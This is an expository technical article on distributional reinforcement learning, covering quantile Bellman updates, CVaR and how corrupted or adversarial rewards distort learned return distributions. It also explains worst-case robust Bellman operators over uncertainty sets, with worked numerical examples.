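# Robust Bellman operators and pessimistic value estimates in distributional reinforcement learning with corrupted rewards

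## Return distributions, quantiles and the Bellman update

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, acts, receives a numerical reward for the result, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. Most methods estimate value, the average total reward the agent can expect from a given situation onwards. Distributional reinforcement learning estimates the whole probability distribution of that total, so it can distinguish a gamble with a rare disaster from a steady, mediocre result with the same average.

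Either kind of estimate can be wrong because data are scarce, rewards are noisy, or somebody has tampered with the rewards. Researchers have developed two kinds of remedy. Pessimistic methods deliberately estimate low so that errors lead to caution. Outlier-resistant methods aim to estimate correctly even when some of the data are bad. The literature uses the phrase "robust Bellman operator" for both, although a method can have either property without the other. Both remedies change the Bellman update.

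### Decision processes and values

The standard model of the agent's situation is the Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states s, a set of actions a, a probability for each next state given the present state and action, a distribution for the reward R of each step, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the reward and the next state depend only on the present state and action. The agent chooses its actions using a policy π, which gives each action a probability in each state.

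The return is the discounted sum of future rewards, R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ and so on. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away has a weight of about a third, and if every reward lies between 0 and 1, the return is at most 1/(1 − γ) = 10. The return is random because rewards and transitions are random, and often the policy is too. The value function Q(s,a) is the mean return when the agent takes action a in state s and follows the policy π from then on.

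### The Bellman operator

The return from now on equals the present reward plus γ times the return from the next state. Averaging both sides gives a rule, the Bellman operator T, that turns any table of guessed values into a new table:

T Q(s,a) = E[R] + γ E[Q(S′,A′)]

Here E stands for the average, S′ is the random next state, and A′ is the action π picks there. The table of true values is a fixed point of T, meaning that T leaves it unchanged.

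T is also a γ-contraction: it brings any two tables closer together by a factor of at least γ. Let D be the largest disagreement between two tables Q₁ and Q₂ over all states and actions. The reward terms cancel in the difference, which leaves

|T Q₁(s,a) − T Q₂(s,a)| = γ |E[Q₁(S′,A′) − Q₂(S′,A′)]|
≤ γ E|Q₁(S′,A′) − Q₂(S′,A′)| ≤ γD.

T therefore has only one fixed point, since the distance between two of them would be at most γ times itself and so must be zero. Iteration converges to that point from any start. After k applications of T, the largest error is at most γᵏ times its initial value, so it falls below 1% of that value within 44 applications for γ = 0.9 and 459 for γ = 0.99.

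To find the best policy rather than evaluate a given one, an agent replaces the average over A′ with the maximum of Q(S′,a′) over actions a′. The result is the Bellman optimality operator, which Q-learning applies to sampled transitions. It is also a γ-contraction, because the maxima of two lists never differ by more than the largest difference between corresponding entries.

### From the mean to the whole distribution

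A mean can describe an outcome that never occurs. DeepMind (2017) illustrated this with a train journey. If the journey takes 15 minutes on four days in five and 30 minutes on the fifth, the average is 18 minutes, which is never the actual journey time.

Bellemare, Dabney and Munos (2017), in *A Distributional Perspective on Reinforcement Learning*, took the averages out of Bellman's equation and worked with the return distribution Z(s,a), whose mean is Q(s,a). The distributional Bellman operator reads

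T Z(s,a) = R + γ Z(S′,A′),

where the equals sign means that the two sides have the same probability distribution. To compute the right-hand side, take the return distribution of each possible next state and action, shrink it towards zero by the factor γ, shift it by the reward, and mix the results in proportion to their probabilities. The idea itself is old, and Bellemare and his co-authors traced it to work of the 1970s and 1980s; their case was that agents should learn the distribution for its own sake.

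Whether this operator contracts depends on how we measure the distance between two distributions. A distribution's quantile function gives, for each level τ between 0 and 1, the value below which the return falls with probability τ. Wasserstein distances are computed from the gap between the two quantile functions at each level. W₁ is the average gap, Wₚ is the p-th root of the average p-th power of the gap, and W∞ is the largest gap. For example, if one distribution puts equal weight on 0, 2, 4 and 10, and another on 1, 2, 4 and 6, the gaps are 1, 0, 0 and 4, so W₁ is 1.25 and W∞ is 4.

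Bellemare and colleagues proved that the distributional operator for a fixed policy is a γ-contraction in the largest Wasserstein distance over all states and actions. If two estimates of the return distribution are updated with the same reward, next state and next action, adding the reward shifts both equally, and discounting multiplies every gap between them by γ. As before, there is one fixed point, the true return distribution, and iteration converges to it. The operator is not a contraction in total variation, which measures how much probability sits in different places but ignores how far apart those places are. For example, a certain return of 0 and a certain return of 1 are as far apart as total variation allows, and they remain so after discounting by γ.

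The guarantee fails once the agent also chooses the best action by its mean. In an example from the same paper, one action always returns 0 and another returns 1 + e or −1 + e with equal probability, where e is small and positive. The second action has the higher mean, by e. If its estimated returns are all 2e too low, the agent switches to the first action, and the estimated return one step earlier changes from this gamble to a certain 0. With e = 0.01, a W₁ error of 0.02 grows to an error of 1 in a single update. The means still converge to the optimal values at the usual speed, but the distributions may not converge to any fixed point.

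### Learning quantiles from samples

A computer cannot store an arbitrary distribution, so each algorithm uses an approximation. C51, from the paper by Bellemare and his co-authors, fixes 51 possible returns and learns their probabilities. *Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Quantile Regression* (Dabney, Rowland and colleagues, 2017) introduced QR-DQN, a version of the Atari-playing deep Q-network (DQN) that gives a set of returns equal probabilities and learns the values of those returns. *Implicit Quantile Networks for Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Dabney, Ostrovski and colleagues, 2018) introduced IQN, whose network takes the level τ as an input and can therefore output the quantile at any level.

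When m locations θ₁ to θₘ each carry probability 1/m, the W₁ error is smallest if each θᵢ is the quantile at the midpoint of its slice of probability, τᵢ = (2i − 1)/(2m). For m = 10 these midpoints are 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95. Replacing two distributions by their m midpoint quantiles never increases the W∞ distance between them, so the Bellman update followed by this replacement is still a γ-contraction in W∞. Its fixed point differs a little from the true return distribution, and the difference disappears as m grows.

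Training the locations by directly minimizing the Wasserstein distance to sampled returns fails, because the distance averaged over small samples has its minimum in the wrong place. Quantile regression, long used in economics, avoids this problem with an asymmetric loss. For a sample z and an estimate θ, let u = z − θ. The loss is τu when the sample lies above the estimate and (1 − τ)|u| when it lies below. At τ = 0.9, an estimate one unit too low has a loss of 0.9, and an estimate one unit too high has a loss of 0.1. The average upward pull on θ is τ times the probability that a sample lands above it, and the downward pull is (1 − τ) times the probability that one lands below. The two balance when a share τ of the samples lies below θ, which makes θ the τ-quantile.

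This loss has a kink at zero, where its slope jumps instead of shrinking gradually to zero. "Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Quantile Regression", which introduced QR-DQN, hypothesized that the kink would hamper a neural network. Its quantile Huber loss is quadratic while |u| is at most a threshold κ and linear beyond it, with the same asymmetric weights. On 57 Atari games, the median score rose from 199% of a human baseline with the plain loss to 211% with κ = 1, while C51 had reached 178%. Smoothing makes the estimate less accurate because the minimum no longer falls exactly on the quantile. The minimum moves towards an expectile, an asymmetric version of the mean, and moves further as κ grows relative to the spread of returns.

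In a table of states, without a neural network, the update for the plain loss is short:

θᵢ ← θᵢ + η (τᵢ − share of targets below θᵢ)

The step size is η, and the targets are r + γθⱼ(s′), one for each quantile of the next state. Take m = 4, γ = 0.9, η = 0.4 and an observed reward of 2. If the next state's quantiles are 0, 2, 4 and 10, the targets are 2, 3.8, 5.6 and 11.

| Level τᵢ | Present estimate | Share of targets below it | Change | New estimate |
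|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.125 | 1 | 0 | +0.05 | 1.05 |
| 0.375 | 1.5 | 0 | +0.15 | 1.65 |
| 0.625 | 6 | 0.75 | −0.05 | 5.95 |
| 0.875 | 12 | 1 | −0.05 | 11.95 |

The calculation uses only the order of the targets and estimates, which becomes important once rewards are corrupted. If the highest target were 1,000 instead of 11, the first three rows would not change and the last estimate would rise by 0.05 to 12.05.

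### How many samples quantile learning needs

Earlier theory showed that quantile updates eventually converge, but results on how fast they converge date from 2026. *Statistical Efficiency and Inference of Quantile Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Cheng, Peng and Zhang, 2026) studies a learner that draws n samples for every state-action pair, builds an empirical model from them and solves that model for m quantiles. It bounds the W∞ error by a multiple of √(m/n), up to logarithmic factors. Under this bound, going from 50 quantiles to the 200 used in QR-DQN would quadruple the samples needed to guarantee the same accuracy. *A Finite-Sample Analysis of Quantile Temporal-Difference Learning* (Cheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) finds the same dependence for the step-by-step update worked through above, with the number of update rounds in place of n and a suitably tuned, shrinking step size.

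The factor √m comes from the outermost quantiles. With m = 200, the lowest one sits at level 0.0025, where returns may be so rare that a small error in an estimated probability moves the quantile a long way. Cheng and Zhang (2026), in *Near Minimax Rates for Quantile Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, showed when this increases the overall error. If the probability density of the rewards stays above some positive constant over the whole reward range, the error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n however many quantiles the learner keeps, even in W∞. If the density falls to zero at the ends of the range, W₁ and W₂ keep that rate, because each quantile carries a weight of only 1/m in the average. For p above 2, however, large errors in the extreme quantiles matter more, and their bound on the Wₚ error has an extra factor of m^(1/2 − 1/p), which approaches √m as p grows. They also constructed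 a two-state process in which no estimator can avoid this growth, apart from logarithmic factors.

These results hold for a fixed policy, a finite table of states and actions, a simulator that the learner can query at any state and action, and clean rewards between 0 and 1. Their constants depend on the decision process, so they give rates but not specific sample sizes. Learning to choose actions can be harder than evaluating a fixed policy, even when the learner estimates only average returns. According to *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026), once there are two or more actions, the best sample bound for Q-learning is worse than the bound for methods that first build a model by a factor of about 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 at γ = 0.99.

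### Conditional value at risk

An agent with a return distribution can consider more than the mean. The most common cautious criterion is conditional value at risk (CVaR). *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) defines CVaR at level α as the expected return in the worst α-fraction of outcomes, which is the average of the quantile function from level 0 to α.

Suppose an agent has learned ten quantiles for an action, each with probability 0.1: −20, −5, 2, 6, 8, 10, 12, 14, 17 and 26. Their mean is 7. CVaR at level 0.2 is the average of the lowest two, −12.5. At level 0.25, the third quantile gets half weight, so CVaR is (−20 − 5 + 0.5 × 2)/2.5 = −9.6. At level 1, CVaR equals the mean. An agent that compares means would prefer this action to one that always returns 5, but an agent that compares CVaR at level 0.2 would not.

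CVaR is also easier to estimate than a single extreme quantile. It averages the gaps over a share α of the levels, so its error is at most the W₁ error divided by α. For a fixed α, it therefore keeps the 1/√n rate of Cheng and Zhang however finely the learner divides the distribution, even where the lowest quantile does not. The error can still be large when α is small. For a CVaR over the worst one per cent, it can be a hundred times the W₁ error.

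### Two kinds of uncertainty

The learned distribution describes return randomness, the spread of outcomes that remains even with unlimited data. It does not describe estimation uncertainty, which is the learner's ignorance and would shrink with more data. Bellemare et al. and Dabney et al., who introduced QR-DQN, both made this distinction from the start.

Two slot machines each pay 0 or 10 with equal odds. An agent has played the first 10,000 times, so it can estimate the mean payout to within about 0.1, but the next payout is still just as unpredictable. It has played the second machine three times and won 10 each time, which has a probability of one in eight. The distribution it learns from those three plays is a single point at 10, so the second machine appears to carry no risk and its estimated CVaR is 10 at every level. The first machine's CVaR at level 0.2 is 0. An agent that maximises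 CVaR to avoid risk will therefore choose the second machine, even though it has almost no data on it.

Low quantiles protect against bad luck when the learner has estimated the return distribution well. Protecting against uncertainty about the distribution itself requires another measure, such as the disagreement among several independently trained estimates or a count of how often each action appears in the data.

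### Fixed datasets and overestimation

Lack of knowledge is most dangerous in offline learning, where the agent learns from a fixed dataset of recorded states, actions, rewards and next states and cannot try actions itself. Hospital records and driving logs are typical datasets. An action that the dataset rarely or never contains in a given state is called out-of-distribution. A table of values has no entry for an action nobody took, but a neural network still estimates its value by extrapolating from other cases.

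The agent maximises over such numbers, which does more harm than averaging them would, because the maximum of noisy estimates is too high on average even when each estimate is right on average. Suppose two actions are both worth 0, and each estimate is independently off by +1 or −1 with equal odds. The larger estimate is +1 in three cases out of four and −1 in the fourth, so it averages 0.5 instead of 0. With ten such actions it averages almost 1. The Bellman update then carries the excess into the preceding state, where another maximisation adds to it. If every state contributes an excess of 0.5 and γ = 0.9, the total bias b satisfies b = 0.9(b + 0.5), which gives 4.5, nine times the excess from a single state.

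Ma, Jayaraman and Bastani (2021) point out in *Conservative Offline Distributional Reinforcement Learning* that maximisation favours the actions whose estimates vary most, because some of those estimates will be high by chance, and that these are the actions to avoid in a safety-critical setting. An online agent can correct an overestimate by trying the action, receiving less than it predicted, and lowering the estimate. An offline agent can't try the action, so conservative methods add a penalty that lowers the estimates of actions that rarely appear in the data.

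Learning a whole return distribution does not remove overestimation bias. QR-DQN still picks the action with the highest estimated mean, and its designers expected it to overestimate values much as the ordinary deep Q-network does. *Controlling Overestimation Bias with Truncated Mixture of Continuous Distributional Quantile Critics* (2020) introduced a remedy specific to quantile learners.

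## What corrupted rewards do to a learned return distribution

This kind of overestimation arises even when every recorded reward is correct. Rewards can also be wrong, because sensors fail, human raters disagree or mislead, and attackers tamper with data. How well a learner can still recover the true return distribution depends on how the errors enter the rewards.

### Kinds of corruption

Zero-mean noise adds an independent error to each true reward. The errors average zero, so they leave the mean return unchanged and ordinary Q-learning still finds the right values with enough data, but they widen the return distribution. Noise with variance v at every step adds v(1 + γ² + γ⁴ + …) = v/(1 − γ²) to the variance of the return. At γ = 0.9, the added variance is 5.3v. An agent that ranks actions by CVaR will treat this extra spread as risk. To recover the true distribution, the learner has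 to know the noise distribution and remove its effect.

Under Huber contamination, named after the statistician Peter Huber, the learner sees a reward from the true distribution with probability 1 − ε at each step and a reward chosen by an adversary with probability ε. The adversary's reward can have any size and can depend on the state and the history, but the corrupted steps are selected independently at random and the adversary cannot influence which they are. Maity and Mitra (2026), in *Corruption-Tolerant Asynchronous Q-learning with Near-Optimal Rates*, point out that the true rewards can be recovered exactly when each state-action pair has one fixed true reward and ε is below one half. Most observations of that reward are then identical and correct, so their median is the true value.

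If the true rewards are themselves random, some error remains however much data the learner collects. Suppose the learner sees a reward of 0 in 95% of observations and 100 in the other 5%, and knows that ε = 0.05. The true reward may always be 0, with the adversary inserting every 100. Or the true reward may be 100 about 5.3% of the time, with the adversary inserting only zeros. Both cases produce the same observations, but the true means are 0 and 5.3, so any estimate is off by at least 2.6 in at least one of them. Maity and Mitra used this kind of ambiguity to prove a lower bound. If the true rewards have a standard deviation of up to σ, then for every learner there is a decision process on which its value estimates are off by at least a constant times σ√ε/(1 − γ), with probability at least one quarter. In *Adversarially-Robust TD Learning with Markovian Data*, Maity and Mitra (2025) had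 found an unavoidable term of order ε when evaluating a fixed policy. The two results agree because the 2025 bound is on the squared error.

Strong contamination gives the adversary more power than Huber contamination does. *Robust Q-Learning under Corrupted Rewards* (Maity and Mitra, 2024) studies a version in which the adversary knows the decision process, sees the learner's data, and then chooses which rewards to alter, up to a share ε of all rounds so far. If an action pays 100 in 4% of plays and 0 otherwise, this adversary, with a budget of 5%, can in the long run replace nearly every 100 with a 0, making the action look worthless. A Huber adversary with the same budget cannot single out the wins, so about 3.8% of the observations would still show them. Even so, the paper gives an algorithm whose remaining error under strong contamination is also of order √ε.

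A bounded perturbation can change every reward, but each by at most some amount b. The errors in one return then add up to at most b(1 + γ + γ² + …) = b/(1 − γ). Under a fixed policy, the mean and every quantile of the return therefore shift by at most this limit, which is 1 when b = 0.1 and γ = 0.9. The best action stays the best if its value exceeds that of every alternative by more than twice the limit. With a smaller margin, the learner may choose the wrong action, and more data with the same corruption will not help.

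The last kind of corruption is systematic error in a reward model, a learned function that supplies the rewards and is often trained on human judgements. If the model is wrong about a state and action, it makes the same error on every visit. The observations then have no clean majority, so a mean, a median and a trimmed mean all give the same wrong number. Some of these errors are harmless. For example, adding one constant to every reward in a task that never ends raises all values equally and does not change the ranking of actions. To correct the others, the learner needs another source of information, such as a set of verified rewards.

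### Ordinary Q-learning solves the wrong problem

The 2024 paper by Maity and Mitra contains two results on ordinary Q-learning, and both need only Huber contamination. The first identifies where the estimates end up. With suitably shrinking step sizes, they converge with probability 1 to the fixed point of a perturbed Bellman optimality operator,

T̃ Q(s,a) = R̃(s,a) + γ E[max Q(S′,a′)],

where the maximum runs over the next actions a′, and R̃(s,a) is the mean of the observed rewards: 1 − ε times the true mean plus ε times the mean of the adversary's rewards. The proof is short. Q-learning on contaminated rewards is the same as Q-learning on another decision process with the same transitions and different rewards, and the usual convergence theorem applies to that process. More data therefore brings the estimates closer to the wrong values.

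The second result is that the wrong values can lie arbitrarily far from the right ones, even for small ε. Maity and Mitra prove it with a process of five states. In the first state the agent chooses between L, which pays d, and R, which pays −d. Either choice leads with the same probability to a state that pays 1 per step for as long as the agent stays there, and otherwise to a state that pays nothing for ever. The future is therefore worth the same amount after L as after R. The adversary attacks only the first choice, and with probability ε shows the learner −C after L and +C after R. The attack size is

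C = ((2 − ε)d + κ)/ε,

where κ is a positive number that the adversary is free to choose (it has nothing to do with the threshold of the Huber loss). For d = 1, ε = 0.05 and κ = 1, this gives C = (1.95 + 1)/0.05 = 59.

| Action | True mean reward | Mean observed reward |
|---|---|---|
| L | 1 | 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 59 = −2 |
| R | −1 | 0.95 × (−1) + 0.05 × 59 = 2 |

The learner now prefers R, the worse action, and both of its value estimates are off by 2d + κ = 3. κ can be arbitrarily large, so the error can be too. For example, an attack size of C = 20,039 produces an error of 1,002. Any C above 19 is enough just to reverse the choice.

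A learner that knew all true rewards to lie between −1 and 1 could ignore a reward of 59. Maity and Mitra note that this rule fails when the true rewards have no known limit. It also gives no protection when two actions have similar mean rewards. Suppose all rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the true means are 0.52 and 0.48. An adversary who replaces 5% of the first action's rewards with 0 and 5% of the second's with 1 changes the observed means to 0.494 and 0.506. This reverses the actions' ranking, even though every corrupted reward lies within the permitted range.

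An adversary can also aim for particular values. Maity and Mitra showed in 2025 that the same contamination can make temporal-difference learning (TD), the standard step-by-step method for evaluating a fixed policy, converge to any value function the adversary likes. In a table of states, the recipe follows from Bellman's equation. To plant the values V, the adversary needs the mean observed reward in each state to equal V(s) − γE[V(S′)], so the corrupted reward must be

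C(s) = (V(s) − γE[V(S′)] − (1 − ε)R(s))/ε.

A single state that gives a reward of 1 at every step and leads back to itself has a true value of 10 at γ = 0.9. To raise the learned value to 100, an adversary must raise the mean observed reward to 10. If it can corrupt a fraction ε = 0.05 of the rewards, it can do this by setting each of those to (10 − 0.95)/0.05 = 181.

### The quantile update has a limited step

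These attacks work because the ordinary update moves an estimate in proportion to the prediction error. With a step size of η = 0.1, one corrupted reward of 10,000 moves it by about 1,000. The quantile update depends only on whether each target is above or below the estimate, so a single reward always moves an estimate by less than η, here 0.1. The quantile Huber loss of Dabney and colleagues also limits the step, because its slope stops growing beyond the threshold.

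*The Statistical Benefits of Quantile Temporal-Difference Learning for Value Estimation* (Rowland, Tang and colleagues, 2023) tests whether this helps when only the mean is needed. It compares TD with the average of 128 learned quantiles on nine small problems, which combine three kinds of transition (a fixed cycle, sparse random and dense random) with three kinds of reward (deterministic, Gaussian and exponential). Each method ran for 1,000 updates at a range of learning rates. The quantile learner had the smaller squared error in every problem with random transitions, even when the rewards were deterministic. It also tolerated learning rates above the best one much better than TD did. Its advantage was substantial when the rewards had infinite variance.

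TD was far more accurate than the quantile learner on the fixed cycle with deterministic rewards. Every target there is exact, and TD with a learning rate of 1 copies it, while the quantile learner moves towards it in small steps however far away it is. As Rowland and colleagues added more Gaussian noise to the rewards on this cycle, the quantile learner's accuracy steadily improved relative to TD's.

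The limit on update size explains only part of the gain. The same researchers built a variant with equally limited updates that learns quantiles of the reward plus γ times the next state's mean, instead of quantiles of the full return. It generally did worse than the full method, and worse than TD in several random environments. They attribute the difference to the full method averaging each update over many targets, which makes its updates less variable. The advantage also doesn't extend to every distributional method. Rowland and colleagues point to earlier work in which C51-type methods often estimated the mean exactly as TD does. *Exploring the Training Robustness of Distributional Reinforcement Learning against Noisy State Observations* (2021) derives bounded gradients for C51-type losses too, but it studies noise in the observed states, so the result doesn't apply to corrupted rewards.

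Heavy tails are also a different problem from contamination. A rare, genuine reward of 1,000 is part of the true mean, so a good estimator should eventually give it full weight, while giving a planted reward of the same size none. The experiments measured how quickly the learner approaches the mean of the distribution that generated its data, which is the wrong mean when the data is contaminated.

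### Quantile learning converges to the corrupted distribution

*An Analysis of Quantile Temporal-Difference Learning* (Rowland, Munos and colleagues, 2023) proves that the quantile update converges with probability 1 to the fixed points of the distributional Bellman operator followed by the reduction to m quantiles. The theorem covers all reward distributions with a finite mean. Proofs for TD usually require a finite variance too, but this one does not because the size of each quantile update is limited. The theorem therefore still applies when an adversary draws bad rewards from a fixed distribution with a finite mean. In that case, the limited updates help guarantee that the learner converges to the corrupted return distribution, rather than protecting it from the corruption.

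The number of quantiles affects how badly this distorts the estimated mean. In the earlier attack with C = 59, if the episode ends after the first reward, the observed reward of L is 1 in 95% of cases and −59 in 5%. A quantile learner then estimates −59 at quantile levels below 0.05 and 1 at levels above 0.05.

| Number of quantiles m | Estimates at −59 | Average of all estimates |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0 | 1 |
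| 16 | 1 | −2.75 |
| 128 | 6 | −1.81 |
| 200 | 10 | −2 |

The figures for R are the same with the signs reversed, so the learner with eight quantiles chooses correctly and the other three do not. With m quantiles, the lowest level is 1/(2m), and corrupted values enter the learned quantiles once that level falls below ε. At 5% contamination, this happens with more than ten quantiles. QR-DQN's 200 quantiles would exclude corrupted values only if contamination were below 0.25%.

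Using few quantiles can make the value estimate less accurate on clean data. Rowland and colleagues showed that with m quantiles and unlimited training, the error of the averaged quantiles is at most the range of the rewards divided by 2m(1 − γ)². For rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.9, this bound is 0.25 with 200 quantiles and 6.25 with eight, while returns range from 0 to 10. They also proved that the error vanishes as m grows, for any reward distribution with a finite mean. On contaminated data, the estimate therefore approaches the contaminated mean as m grows, which is the same value TD would converge to.

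The limited step delays the damage. Suppose all 128 estimates for L start at the correct value of 1 and η is 0.1. The lowest estimate drifts down by an average of 0.1 × (0.05 − 0.0039) = 0.0046 per update, so it takes about 13,000 updates to reach −59. The sixth-lowest, whose level is only just below 0.05, takes about 85,000. By contrast, the ordinary update covers 99% of the distance from 1 to its false mean of −2 in an average of 44 updates. The quantile learner takes proportionally longer to absorb a larger attack, so a short training run may end before much harm is done.

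Brief attacks also do less lasting harm than sustained ones. Cheng and colleagues showed that, for the quantile update with a constant step size η, the influence of the starting values decays geometrically, leaving random fluctuation of order √η. Estimates displaced by a burst of bad rewards can therefore recover once the burst ends, if the clean rewards satisfy the paper's smoothness conditions. If the contamination continues, the estimates converge to the wrong target under the same theory.

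### Contamination accumulates along the return

The example with one reward understates the problem, because a return adds up many rewards and any of them may be corrupt. With 5% contamination at every step, the chance that 20 rewards in a row are all clean is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, so about 64% of 20-step returns contain at least one corrupted reward.

Suppose every true reward is 1, an adversary independently replaces each reward with −59 with probability 5%, and there is no discounting. A 20-step return is 20 without corruption, and each corrupted reward lowers it by 60. About 36% of returns contain no corrupted reward, 38% contain one and 26% contain two or more. The median return is therefore −40, the same as the mean over all returns, so using the median instead of the mean does not reduce the error, even though the median of each individual reward is still 1. Fewer than half of returns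 are free of corruption once the horizon reaches 14 steps at 5% contamination, or 69 steps at 1%.

The same reasoning limits what can be learned from observed quantiles in general. Under Huber contamination, the observed distribution of a reward is a mixture with weight 1 − ε on the true one. The quantile observed at level τ must then be a true quantile at some level between (τ − ε)/(1 − ε) and τ/(1 − ε), as long as both lie between 0 and 1. For the median of a single reward at ε = 0.05, the range is 0.474 to 0.526, a small distortion. A return over n steps is also a mixture, with weight (1 − ε)ⁿ on the true return distribution. For 20 steps the contaminated share is 0.64, and substituting this for ε gives a range of −0.39 to 1.39 for the median. Both ends fall outside 0 to 1, so the observed median return could be any number.

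Discounting reduces the effect of a corrupted reward on the return only if the size of the corruption is limited. At γ = 0.9, a reward 20 steps ahead is weighted by 0.12, so an adversary without a limit can offset the discount by making the corruption about eight times larger.

A quantile learner does not observe whole returns, but its Bellman update accumulates corruption in the same way. The next state's corrupted estimates enter the current state's targets, where new corruption is added. A learner with fewer than 1/(2ε) quantiles is an exception because none of its estimates reaches the extreme values, so it passes none back to the preceding state. Its quantiles still shift a little at each step. In effect, it trims every one-step target before using it, which suggests that a deliberate defence should also act at that point.

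### Cleaning rewards or cleaning returns

If a learner discards the extremes or takes the median only after learning the return distribution, clean data may not be in the majority. Relying on the low quantiles is even worse if the adversary pushes rewards down. In the one-step example, CVaR at level 0.2 is −14 for L and −1 for R, so the cautious agent also picks the wrong action. An attack size just above 7 is enough to mislead it, compared with 19 for an agent that compares means. Pessimism guards against trusting high estimates too readily, but here the adversary misleads the agent with falsely low rewards.

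It is better to correct for corruption in individual rewards, before the Bellman update combines them with the next state's estimate. On average, 95% of the rewards recorded for one state and action are clean, and clean rewards remain the majority however long the episode lasts. The median is appropriate only if the true reward is fixed or symmetrically distributed. If an action gives a reward of 100 in 4% of plays and 0 otherwise, the median reward is 0 but the mean is 4. Maity and Mitra therefore use a trimmed mean, which limits the influence of the most extreme observations.

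Using a robust estimate of the mean reward in the update protects the value function Q but does not restore the return distribution, because it removes the genuine randomness of the rewards along with the corruption. A distributional learner needs the clean distribution of each reward, and contamination permanently hides part of it. At levels below ε, the range given above extends down to 0, so with 5% contamination the adversary can control the entire lowest 5% of the observed rewards. No method can recover the CVaR of a single reward at level 0.05 from those observations without further assumptions about the true rewards or the attack.

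In *The Distributional Reward Critic Framework for Reinforcement Learning Under Perturbed Rewards*, Chen, Zhu and Perrault (2024) take the reward-level approach by training a separate critic to estimate the distribution of the rewards and the perturbation while the agent learns. Earlier methods assumed that the learner knows the perturbation in advance, has access to clean rewards, or faces a perturbation that leaves the best policy unchanged. Under the more general perturbations they studied, their method had the highest return or tied for it in 44 of 48 settings, compared with 11 for the best competing method.

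Cleaning single rewards requires repeated observations of the same state and action, or a model that can pool similar ones. The upper bound in the 2026 paper by Maity and Mitra reflects this, since its corruption term is inversely proportional to how often the learner visits the rarest state-action pair. In tasks where only the final step gives a reward, cleaning rewards and cleaning returns are the same. Each return then contains only one reward that could be corrupted, so the share of contaminated returns stays at ε regardless of episode length.

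## The robust Bellman operator as a worst case over possible models

Cleaning the rewards gives one kind of robustness. In an older sense from operations research, a policy is robust if it still does well when the world differs from the model the agent planned with. Nilim and El Ghaoui (2003), in *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, observed that the best policy can be very sensitive to the transition probabilities, which are often hard to estimate accurately. Their solution, like that of Iyengar (2002) in *Robust dynamic programming*, was to plan for the worst model that is still plausible. Both works appeared in journals in 2005, and the later theory builds on them.

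### A minimum inside the backup

The ordinary Bellman update uses one estimated distribution of the next state for each state and action, known as the nominal model. The worst-case Bellman operator replaces it with an uncertainty set U(s,a), a collection of distributions that includes the nominal one:

T_U Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ min E_P[V(S′)], where V(s′) = max Q(s′,a′).

The minimum runs over the distributions P in U(s,a), and the maximum over the next actions a′. If U(s,a) contains only the nominal distribution, the robust operator reduces to the Bellman optimality operator.

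A common choice for U(s,a) is every distribution within a distance σ of the nominal one. If the distance is total variation, the worst case moves probability σ from the best next states to the worst state. Suppose the next state is worth 10, 6 or 2 with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and no state is worth less than 2. The nominal average is 7.2. With σ = 0.1, the worst distribution has probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, and the average falls to 6.4.

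Total variation allows a jump to a state that the nominal model never reaches. The χ² divergence (the average squared relative change in probability) and the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence (an average log-ratio of probabilities), two other common measures, only allow reweighting of outcomes that are already possible under the nominal model, so they rule out such jumps. Nilim and El Ghaoui used KL sets and showed that the robust recursion has the same worst-case computational complexity as the ordinary Bellman recursion.

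### Rectangularity

The operator takes a separate minimum for each state and action, so its result is the worst-case value only if the model can vary separately for each state-action pair. This property is called rectangularity. Researchers describe this setup as a game against an imagined opponent, "nature", who picks the model. Iyengar proved that under rectangularity the main results of dynamic programming carry over to the robust problem, for both finite and infinite horizons.

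The robust Bellman recursion can be too pessimistic when the same unknown parameter affects more than one state. For example, an agent has to pass two checks in a row to earn a reward of 1. It passes the first with probability p and the second with probability 1 − p, where p is an unknown number between 0.2 and 0.8. The chance of passing both is p(1 − p), which is at least 0.16. The recursion works backwards and uses the worst p for each check separately, which is 0.8 for the second and 0.2 for the first. The agent then passes each check with probability 0.2, so the recursion gives 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. No single p between 0.2 and 0.8 gives that result. It is still a valid lower bound, but it is only a quarter of the true worst case.

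A weaker assumption, s-rectangularity, lets nature choose separately for each state but link the actions within it. Achab and Neu (2021), in *Robustness and risk management via distributional dynamic programming*, note that the best robust policy may then have to randomise. Suppose nature decides which of two doors leads to a prize. An agent that always opens the same door gets nothing in the worst case, while an agent that tosses a coin gets the prize half the time. Under full rectangularity, nature could leave both doors empty, so the coin would not help. Lu, Sester and Zhang (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Deep Q-learning*, point out that without any rectangularity assumption, robust decision processes are NP-hard in general. This means that no efficient general algorithm is known or expected.

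### The worst-case operator is still a contraction

The proof needs one more fact than the proof for the ordinary operator: two minima differ by no more than the functions being minimised. Let Q₁ and Q₂ be two tables with a largest disagreement of D, and let V₁ and V₂ be their maxima over actions, which also differ by at most D in every state. For any one distribution P, the averages E_P[V₁] and E_P[V₂] then differ by at most D too. Let P₂ be the distribution in U(s,a) that minimises E_P[V₂]. Then

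min E_P[V₁] ≤ E_P₂[V₁] ≤ E_P₂[V₂] + D = min E_P[V₂] + D.

Swapping the two tables gives the opposite inequality, so the minima differ by at most D. The rewards cancel and discounting multiplies the difference by γ, so the operator is a γ-contraction with exactly one fixed point. If the reward is also uncertain, the same argument applies to the joint minimum of r + γE_P[V].

Under rectangularity, the fixed point of the robust Bellman operator for a given policy is the policy's lowest value over all permitted models. Rectangularity guarantees that the minimising distributions at every state and action together form a permitted model, and the policy's value in that model is the fixed point. In any other permitted model every backup is at least as large, so the policy's value is too.

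### When the rewards are uncertain

Suppose the transitions are known but each reward may be off by up to ρ in either direction. The worst reward is r − ρ, so the backup subtracts ρ at every step. In a task that never ends, this lowers every value by ρ/(1 − γ), the limit given earlier for a bounded perturbation. Because every value falls by the same amount, the agent behaves as before.

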